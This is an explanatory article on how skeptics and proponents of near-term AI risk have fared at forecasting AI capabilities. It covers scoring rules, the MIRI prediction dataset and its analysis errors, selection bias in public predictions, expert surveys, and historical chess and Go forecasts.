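# How well skeptics and proponents of near-term AI risk have forecast AI capabilities

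## What counts as a forecast, who made them, and how they are scored

An AI forecast is a statement about what artificial intelligence will be able to do and by when. Computer scientists have published AI forecasts since the 1950s, and philosophers, economists, company founders and journalists have joined them. Some forecasts are about a capability milestone, a specific task or test score that an AI system either has or has not reached by a given date. Examples include beating the world chess champion and earning a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Other forecasts are about human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work a person can. A person's timeline is their estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive.

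People now revisit old AI forecasts largely because they disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 of a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and many skeptics were still unmoved. Nobody can yet check such estimates against an outcome, but forecasts about capabilities can be checked once their dates pass, and a good record on those seems like a reason to trust someone about the danger as well.

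The philosopher Williams (2026) cites two forecasts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters (generalists who had done well in forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics) gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach Olympiad gold by 2025. One did so in July 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence soon, wrote a scenario in 2021 for the years up to 2026, and Williams thinks it held up surprisingly well. Williams accepts this record but remains skeptical about how fast and how large the coming change will be.

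Critics of those who worry about AI risk also cite past forecasts. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled that the book's co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

### How soon, and how dangerous

How soon capable AI will arrive and how dangerous it would be are separate questions, though people often conflate them. Informed people who expect it soon have disagreed about the danger, and so have those who expect it later.

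Yudkowsky expects capable AI to arrive soon and to be lethal. *The Problem*, an August 2025 essay by Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, says they would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. It adds that the institute's research leadership would put the chance of human extinction without an aggressive policy response at upward of 90 percent.

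Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, also gives an early date, 2029, for computers with the full range of human intellectual and emotional abilities. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* (2021) includes a passage in which Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith attack that claim. Kurzweil has written about the dangers of advanced technology, but he expects people to merge with their machines and be much better off for it.

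LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, is the usual example of someone who thinks human-level AI is both further off and safe. A review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), places him among those who think today's language models cannot reach human level without a new design. Yet in October 2024 he estimated that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and allowed that it could take much longer. That is late only by the standards of people who expect it in the 2020s.

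Some people also combine long timelines with serious worry. Carl Shulman, who has spent years studying the risks of advanced AI, at one time had a median date near 2080, forty-five years later than a colleague's. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common name for roughly human-level AI, which Field defined more strictly) is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those shares add up to 119 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19 percent agreed with both. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that do not need AGI, and only a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, so the figure shows little more than that some experts hold both views.

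A proponent of near-term AI risk holds that AI could cause a catastrophe within years or a few decades. A skeptic doubts this because progress looks slow, capable AI looks manageable, or both. By these definitions, Kurzweil is a skeptic who shares the proponents' short timelines, while Shulman, whose median forecast is 2080, doesn't fit neatly under either label. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date, but that alone will not settle whether he or Yudkowsky was right about the danger.

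### Turning a remark into a record

Most public remarks about AI are hard to score, often because it is unclear what event the speaker has in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events: a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; people later use it widely in products and workplaces; and later still, it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. AI researchers typically forecast when the capability will exist and economists when the effects will appear, so a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major impact on labor until 2045 may both be correct.

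Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus need a target that somebody can verify, so they choose one narrower than what most people mean by AGI. Narrower targets are easier to reach, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' forecast dates earlier than those from expert surveys.

A usable record of a prediction has seven parts: who made it, that person's field, the date it was made, the exact claim, the deadline, the outcome and a verdict. The verdict is right, too early (the event happened after the date named), too late (it happened before that date), unresolved or too vague to score. A question resolves when it gets a definite answer.

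A recent example comes from Nate Soares, MIRI's president and the other author of the book Shariatmadari reviewed. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, and that he has stopped saving for retirement. Below are the entries for that claim and three others.

| Who | Field | Date made | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
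|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, as a group | Generalist forecasting | 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | End of 2025 | Gold-medal score in July 2025 | Too late |
| LeCun | Machine learning | October 2024 | Human-level AI will take "several years if not a decade", perhaps much longer | None | Not yet reached | Too vague to score |
| MIRI | AI safety | August 2025 | "Moderately surprised" if smarter-than-human AI is still two decades away | About 2045 | Not yet due | Unresolved |
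| Soares | AI safety | October 2026 | Better-than-even odds that humanity has less than ten years left | October 2036 | Not yet due | Unresolved |

How well a forecast can be scored depends a good deal on its wording. Christiano's warning of a "potential" takeover within a year would not be proved wrong if no takeover happened, because something can be possible and not happen. MIRI's "moderately surprised" implies a probability, but readers could put it anywhere from 70 to 95 percent.

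When forecasters revise a date, the revision counts as a new forecast and the original is still scored. Otherwise, they could avoid ever being wrong by moving the deadline every year. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, as Sarma and colleagues note, so both dates count. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast also stands and will be scored separately from his 2045 one. Funk and Smith complained that he talks more about 2045 as 2029 gets closer, but 2045 is his date for a different and larger event, which he calls the singularity.

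A verdict covers only whether the claim came true. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu describes a stricter exercise from 2022 that graded futurists on both their reasoning and their results, and found both generally wrong. Luu then checked the predictions of Zitron, the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu had seen. Few people who score forecasts have scored both skeptics and proponents.

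### Who makes the predictions

Public predictions about AI come from roughly ten communities. Machine-learning researchers build systems that learn from data, the approach behind all of today's leading models. An older community, in symbolic AI, wrote rules and logic by hand and worked alongside cognitive scientists who studied human thought as a form of computation. Roboticists build machines that move around and handle objects. Philosophers have argued over whether machines could think, as the early critic Hubert Dreyfus did, and over what would follow if they could. Futurists such as Kurzweil extrapolate long-term trends in technology.

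Economists mostly ask how AI will affect output and jobs. AI safety researchers study how advanced systems could cause harm or escape human control. Company leaders see systems before they are released, but have a financial interest in what investors believe. Superforecasters have a forecasting method and a track record, but usually no special knowledge of AI. Commentators are the most varied group and include journalists, bloggers and newsletter writers such as Zitron.

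Many people belong to two of these communities. Dario Amodei, for instance, did machine-learning research before running Anthropic. The simplest rule is to classify people by the work they were doing when they made the prediction.

Safety researchers need their own category, even though many trained in machine learning. Field asked people how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, that AGI is too far away to worry about. Safety researchers averaged 1.86, industry staff 2.93 and academics 3.18. The size of the gap is unreliable because only a handful of safety researchers answered, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Its direction is to be expected, since people who thought AGI was remote had less reason to enter the field. Working in safety and seeing AI as dangerous go together so often that it is hard to tell which of the two is associated with accuracy.

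The communities have also made unequal numbers of forecasts. Open Philanthropy (2016) found that three groups accounted for about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in its collection: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Forecasters also differ in their kind of expertise. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and superforecasters for their record of forecasting well on other subjects. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for preferring either group's forecasts of AGI, because AGI has not arrived and so nobody has a record of predicting it.

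### Scoring a probability

Verdicts such as "too early" suit people who name a date. Many forecasters give a probability instead, and a probability of 30 percent is never simply right or wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

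The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are again better in this form. Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 10 percent chance and forecaster B gives it 30 percent.

| | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
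| A (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| B (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

B scores better if the event happens and A scores better if it does not, so one question is not enough to tell who is the better forecaster. Over many such questions, who scores better depends on the fraction of events that happen, q. A's average Brier score is 0.81q + 0.01(1 − q), or 0.01 + 0.80q. B's is 0.49q + 0.09(1 − q), or 0.09 + 0.40q. The two are equal when q is 0.20, so B scores better in the long run only if such events happen more than 20 percent of the time. Under the logarithmic score, the break-even point is about 19 percent.

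The 20 percent figure is midway between the two forecasts because of how the Brier score works. If events happen with frequency q, a forecaster who always says p gets an average Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is the same for every forecaster, so the one whose p is closer to q scores better. For the same reason, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

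The two scores diverge at extreme probabilities. The superforecasters' 2.3 percent forecast for Olympiad gold gives a Brier score of 0.95 and a logarithmic score of 3.77. A forecast of 0.1 percent would have raised the Brier score only slightly, to 0.998, but the logarithmic score would have risen to 6.91. A forecaster who says zero and is wrong gets an infinite logarithmic score. This matters for AI forecasts because "never" and "effectively zero" are common answers.

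One miss on an event given a 2.3 percent chance is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss about one in every 43 such forecasts. A run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence, but AI questions tend to share a cause. One jump in model ability can resolve ten of them at once, so ten such misses are weaker evidence than ten misses on unrelated subjects.

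A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can have it without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 20 of 100 questions turn out "yes", someone who answers 20 percent to all of them is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. Someone who says 80 percent on 20 questions, of which 16 come true, and 5 percent on the other 80, of which 4 come true, is equally well calibrated but has a better Brier score of 0.07.

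### Why deadlines favour different people at different times

Forecasts that something will happen by a given date and forecasts that it won't can be scored at different times. A forecast that something will happen by 2010 can come true on any day before then, and fails if the deadline passes without it. A forecast made in 1990 that something will not happen for 50 years can fail on any day before 2040 but cannot come true until then. In decades of slow progress, people who predicted early arrival therefore accumulate failures, while people who predicted long delays have no scored forecasts. When progress is fast, the predictions of long delays start to fail, often several together and years before their deadlines.

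The Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, show how this can distort a tally. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one of them by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 percent. Williams recounts that AI systems solved one in 2026. The forecasts can therefore be scored fourteen years before the deadline, and the Brier scores are 0.04 for the first group and 0.49 for the second.

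A question about whether AI will do something by 2040 stays open until the event happens or the deadline passes, so the only such questions that can be scored today are those where the event has already happened. Someone who gave high probabilities to everything would score very well on them. Avoiding this bias requires waiting for the deadline or asking forecasters for separate probabilities for each year. A forecaster whose median date is 2060 puts half of their probability on earlier dates, so the forecast does not rule out the event happening before then.

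Predictions of extinction are the extreme case, because they can only be recorded as unresolved or wrong. Yudkowsky's deadline for nanotechnology passed, and the claim had clearly failed. If Soares is right about the next ten years, nobody will be alive to record it. A series of failed extinction predictions is therefore harder to interpret than a series of failed predictions about chess.

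## Public predictions of human-level AI, sorted by the predictor's field

People have predicted when human-level AI would arrive since 1950, in books, lectures, magazine articles and interviews. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for these predictions. They found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Those 95 predictions differ considerably between fields. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed them in *How We're Predicting AI* and concluded that the experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, but that conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet.

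### Turning 95 statements into dates

Stuart Armstrong converted each prediction on the list to a single year, since few people had written something as clear as "a 50 percent chance by 2040". For a range, he took the midpoint. If someone had given a year with 50 percent probability, he used that year, and he counted a survey as one prediction at the median expert's date. Some people had predicted something short of human-level AI, or well beyond it. He left those dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common. He had to judge whether "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. He included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207 as a non-expert prediction, although he says in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stands by it.

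The predicted dates varied widely, and two experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and his co-author Kaj Sotala took these similarities as a sign that expertise added nothing. They had expected this because psychologists find that experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and a person predicting human-level AI gets no feedback until it arrives or the date passes.

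### The wrong column

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the figures 62 and 33 matched a column about how each person had reached their prediction. One label in that column, "expert authority", apparently meant that the prediction rested on expert intuition without further reasons. An AI researcher who offered an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts was counted as an expert. Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups.

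Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. Sotala (2016) argued in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their wider doubts about expert timelines survived, because experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and the psychology of expertise had not changed. Those are reasons to distrust any single predicted date, but they do not show that all fields are equally unreliable.

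Armstrong then redid the analysis with four groups: AGI researchers, futurists, other AI researchers and everyone else. AGI researchers try to build general intelligence directly, whereas most AI researchers work on narrower problems such as reading mammograms. Among AGI researchers, 54 percent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead.

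AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes a separate flaw in the comparison with past failures. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, a third of forecasters predicted human-level AI in ten years, a third in twenty and a third in thirty. By 2011, all the 1980 forecasts have failed, along with the ten- and twenty-year forecasts from 1990 and the ten-year ones from 2000. Half of the failures are ten-year forecasts and only a sixth are thirty-year ones, even though the mix of forecasts was the same each time. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the full set of predictions. If the timelines are similar, later forecasters were probably choosing shorter ones than earlier forecasters did.

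Comparing old and new predictions avoids this problem. Predictions from before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, and the largest gap between the two distributions is about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The exception is the six predictions from before 1980, which all fell below the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance only 1.6 percent of the time. The similarity since then counts a little against forecasters, because we might expect people who were responding to evidence to shorten or lengthen their estimates over the decades.

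### Sixty-five predictions and four groups

According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts also cleaned up the collection by removing survey medians, duplicates, entries that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It added a few that the original search had missed and ended up with 65 predictions.

AI Impacts recorded the earliest year by which a person's statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not, whereas Armstrong had recorded a single date for each prediction. Under the AI Impacts measure, "in about 2045" gives 2045, while "not by 2080" gives no year. Under Armstrong's rules, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded as dates fifty years apart, which the speakers probably did not intend. The years AI Impacts recorded tend to be later than what people really believed, because someone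 who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a date of 3000. The median for the whole collection was 2037, compared with 2030 by Armstrong's method.

A colleague of Grace's then sorted the forecasters by field, using what he knew about them and some web searches. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, calls this method quick and imprecise, and adds that the colleague probably knew some of the dates beforehand.

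| Field | Median before 2000 (people) | Median since 2000 (people) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | None | 2033 (13) |
| Other AI researchers | 1988 (7) | 2051 (16) |
| Futurists | 2031 (8) | 2030 or 2031 (6) |
| Others | 2036 (3) | 2101 (6) |

The later futurist figure has two values because AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives 2031 and the dataset page gives 2030. A one-year difference hardly matters in a group of six people. The firmest result in the table is the 18-year gap between the median predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Of the 13 AGI researchers, 11 gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher.

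The 1988 figure makes AI researchers look much rasher than futurists mostly because the AI researchers in that column made their predictions very early, while the futurists mostly made theirs later. A prediction of human-level AI "in 25 years" means 1988 if made in 1963 and 2020 if made in 1995.

### Which dates have passed

Human-level AI has not arrived, so every predicted date that has passed was too early. At least four of the seven AI researchers who made predictions before 2000 gave such a date. The mathematician I. J. Good gave three dates, all of which have passed. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted 2010, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*.

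However, the early statements were not typical of the field. In 1972, Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. In a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) reports their answers, which can now be scored along with Good's.

| Who | Date made | Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | Machines as capable as a great scientist, and an explosion of science | 1978 | Too early |
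| Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent" machine, more probable than not | 2000 | Too early |
| Good | 1970 | The same machine, around 1994, give or take ten years | 2004 | Too early |
| 27% of Michie's respondents | 1972 | Human-level AI within 20 years | 1992 | Too early |
| 32% of Michie's respondents | 1972 | Human-level AI in 20 to 50 years | 2022 | Too early |
| 42% of Michie's respondents | 1972 | Human-level AI only after more than 50 years | Not before 2022 | Right |

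The largest group in the poll expected the longest wait, and it was right. Nearly three in five respondents predicted human-level AI too early, though most of them had allowed for more than 20 years. The poll offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so it is hard to say how far off the middle group was.

Two of the most famous failed predictions are less clear-cut than their reputation suggests. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. In the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article carelessly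 called Alan Turing "Ronald". However, Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was too early on any ordinary reading.

The doubters of that period deserve credit. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, discussed the worry that machines might get smarter than people and take over, and judged that "this bridge is a long way in the future". In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods of the day could not produce general intelligence. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be poor, but after reading it decided that it was largely correct for roughly the right reasons.

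Muehlhauser found little sign that the AI boom of the early 1980s was a second round of failed promises about human-level AI, though people often count it as one. Companies were excited about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow job. One such program configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated from computing power rather than from the success of expert systems. Senior AI researchers were meanwhile warning against hype, and at a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, they coined the term "AI winter" to describe the collapse they feared. The boom therefore provides very little evidence about whether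 AI researchers could predict when human-level AI would arrive, although it does show something about how investors judged a product.

All four medians for predictions made since 2000 fall after 2026, so at least half of each group's predictions can't be judged yet. If human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, the medians for AGI researchers and futurists will have been the closest. The median for other AI researchers will have been about two decades too late, and the median for "others" about seventy years too late.

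Scorers will have to decide what each person meant by human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) quotes two researchers who answered the same interviewer. Pei Wang had in mind a system that processes information on roughly the same principles as a human, though it might behave quite differently. Nils Nilsson rephrased the question as when AI would do about 80 percent of human jobs as well as people do, a standard that a machine could meet without meeting Wang's.

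### Who enters the field, and who speaks up

AGI researchers may predict early dates partly because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to join the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes this argument. In an invented example, 900 students know the same amount about AI. A third expect human-level AI in 2030, a third in 2060 and a third in 2090, so their average is 2060. If 30 percent of the first group, 20 percent of the second and 10 percent of the third join the field, it will contain 90, 60 and 30 people with those views. Their average prediction is 2050, ten years earlier than that of all the students, even though they know no more about AI than those who didn't join.

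The second filter is whether people in the field publish their predictions. If a third of those who expect human-level AI in 2030 publish their date, but only a sixth of those who expect it in 2060 and a tenth of those who expect it in 2090 do, the public record holds 30, 10 and 3 predictions, with an average of about 2041. That is almost twenty years earlier than the students' average, even though nobody changed their mind.

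Public predictions probably overrepresent people who expect AI soon. Someone who thinks AI is ten years off has more reason to raise an alarm than someone who thinks it is a century off, and publishers prefer the more startling book. Record-keeping can add to the bias. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that the original collection of predictions included Kurzweil's side but not Kapor's. Doubters also tended not to give dates. In his 2012 post *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong noted that nobody in the collection before the 1990s had named a date more than fifty years away, because people that sceptical usually called AI impossible. MIRI, which paid for the collection, has acknowledged that people who thought AI was imminent were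 more likely to make public predictions.

To estimate how early public predictions run, AI Impacts compared them with surveys of similar people. The median date was 2062 among surveyed AI researchers, against 2051 among AI researchers in the collection of public statements. For attendees at a 2009 AGI conference it was 2040, against 2033 in the comparable statements. In one group the public statements gave slightly later dates than the survey, and three surveys appeared to roughly match the statements. Overall, public statements seem to give dates about a decade earlier than surveys do, though AI Impacts elsewhere gives a smaller figure. The comparison is rough, partly because one set of interviews is counted as both a survey and public statements. It may also understate the gap, since the dates taken from statements are often later than the speaker's real median.

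This doesn't prove that AGI researchers are wrong. They might predict better because they are closer to the work, or they might underestimate how long their own projects will take, as most people do. Grace checked whether the shapes of the distributions could distinguish these explanations from selection, and found that the shapes were consistent with all three.

The record also holds fewer independent opinions than its 65 entries suggest. One of the three clusters that make up about 70 percent of it consists of 18 forecasts by futurists who argued with one another on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat in the 1990s. Yudkowsky was among them, and he later co-founded MIRI, the institute that paid for the search. Another 23 forecasts come from interviews by the blogger Alexander Kruel, most of which appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI created. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with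 more contacts in machine learning would have found a different set of dates.

Public predictions of human-level AI do not fit the Maes-Garreau law, which the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly named in 2007. According to the law, people predict great technologies for just before their own deaths, in time to be saved by them. If this were true, a 30-year-old would typically predict a wait of fifty years and a 60-year-old a wait of twenty, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the law and found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

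### Asking different fields the same question

Surveys reduce the bias that comes from counting only people who choose to make public predictions, though people can still decline to answer. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as AI that matches or beats a typical person in most professions. This definition is less demanding than the one in some later surveys. They also asked how HLMI would turn out for humanity if it came.

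| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

The AGI researchers again gave the earliest dates, but they were only ten years ahead of the most-cited authors, compared with a gap of 18 years in the public statements. A smaller gap is to be expected if public statements exaggerate the difference, although the samples are small and the groups do not match exactly. The four groups' median dates for a 10 percent chance of HLMI ranged from 2020 to 2024, and all have passed without it. All four groups therefore get the same Brier score, so the scores don't show which field forecasts better.

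Dreyfus, who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". To check whether other skeptics had also stayed out of the survey, Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who had not replied. Three answered, which was too few to tell.

AGI researchers supplied 72 of the 170 replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey and strongly influenced its headline date of 2040. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, suspected that other specialists would be more cautious. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he put the same question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to 200 authors from leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. The median date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI experts and 2065 among the robotics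 experts. The readers' median was 2039, close to the 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

Walsh's readers predicted human-level AI decades earlier than the experts did, while the outsiders in MIRI's collection predicted it decades later. Neither group represents the public. The outsiders in the collection since 2000 are six people who chose to comment on AI, and Walsh's readers volunteered for a survey just after reading about a machine beating some of the world's best poker players. Knowing that someone is an outsider tells us very little about their timeline unless we also know how they came to make a prediction.

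One cautious forecast from mainstream AI has already come true. In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Walsh reports that none of the 80 who replied chose the next ten years, a period that ended in March 2026. Twenty-five percent said "never", a forecast that can be disproved but not confirmed.

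The groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed disagreed far more about the danger of human-level AI than about when it would arrive. The philosophy conference attendees and the most-cited authors gave dates two years apart, but the philosophers' average probability of an existential catastrophe was more than twice as high. Who ran the survey may explain some of this gap, since both of the more worried groups had attended conferences that Müller helped to organise, and the invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. But computer scientists were already split over the danger in 1972, when Michie asked about the risk of machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

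## Dated predictions from the 1980s to the 2010s: chess, Go, robots and Kurzweil's lists

Most forecasts of human-level AI cannot be checked yet, but most forecasts about board games, gadgets and ten-year research programmes can, and it is often clear which part of the reasoning behind them was wrong.

### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. People had been predicting that result, or ruling it out, for forty years.

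Herbert Simon said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early. Muehlhauser thinks early AI researchers may have been so optimistic partly because they saw chess as the key to machine intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck wrote in 1983 that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected the secret of great chess to be the secret of human thought in general. They added, with hindsight, that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else.

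The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also thought that great chess needed general intelligence, but he took this as a reason to expect a long wait. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. A program that could beat everyone, he thought, might turn down a game, saying it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

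The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave no dates for his claims about the limits of AI. In 1965 he pointed to the weak chess programs of the day and suggested that digital computers might be close to their limits. Two years later the program Mac Hack beat him at chess. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that a good player focuses on a promising part of the board before calculating any moves, and that a program without this ability would have too many possibilities to consider. He later said he had never called any achievement impossible for AI.

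Deep Blue played by examining about 200 million positions a second with specially built chips, not by what Dreyfus called zeroing in, and it could do nothing except play chess. Simon, Hofstadter and Dreyfus had all wrongly assumed that a champion program would need something like human thought. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

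Chess players had a mixed record of predicting how well computers would play. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish master, bet several AI researchers, including John McCarthy, that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, then lost 4–0 to the program Deep Thought in 1989. In 1988 Kasparov said there was no way a computer would beat a grandmaster in tournament play before 2000. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year.

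In the 1980s, programmers could forecast progress in computer chess better from measurements than from any theory of thought. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had versions of his program Belle play each other while searching to different depths. Each extra level of search, meaning one more move by one side, added roughly 200 rating points and took about six times as much computing. Belle reached master strength in 1983 with a rating of about 2,200, so on these figures it needed three more levels to match a champion rated 2,800. That would take a computer 216 (6 × 6 × 6) times as fast, which is nearly eight doublings of speed. If speed doubled every two years, a program would match the champion in about 1998.

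Ray Kurzweil's forecast relied on the same steady growth in computing power. Kurzweil (2010) writes in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* predicted the champion's defeat by 1998. Luu says the book predicted it by 2000. The forecast came true under either date, with one or three years to spare. Extrapolating from hardware worked because extra speed improved chess skill at a known rate, which is not true of most things people want computers to do.

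### Go

Extra speed helped much less in Go. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a simple way to tell who was winning partway through a game. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat people at Go.

Go programs improved quickly after 2006, when the French programmer Rémi Coulom and others began having them play out thousands of semi-random games from each position and choose the moves that won most often. In March 2014 Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a top professional with a head start of four stones. *Wired* asked Coulom that spring when a program would win without a head start. He said maybe ten years, and added that he did not like making predictions.

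The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the same estimate that year in *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to spread concern about AI risk. Go programs had been improving by about one dan, or grade, a year, and he wrote that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. So a leading proponent and one of the world's best Go programmers both suggested a date of about 2024.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1.

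The forecasts failed because the method changed. DeepMind trained neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to suggest good moves and judge who was ahead. The older programs' rate of improvement was little help in predicting what the new ones could do. By the end of 2014, research groups had already published networks that could guess an expert's next move about half the time. Someone following that work had reason to shorten a ten-year estimate, but shortening it to two years would have been bold.

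### Intelligent machines on a schedule

Forecasts of more general abilities erred in the opposite direction. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 and started work in 1982. Muehlhauser describes it as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The planners wanted machines that could hold a conversation, translate between languages and interpret pictures. They thought of intelligence as logical inference over a large store of knowledge, so they set out to build computers that could make inferences very fast and in parallel. The project alarmed American companies, which set up a research consortium in response.

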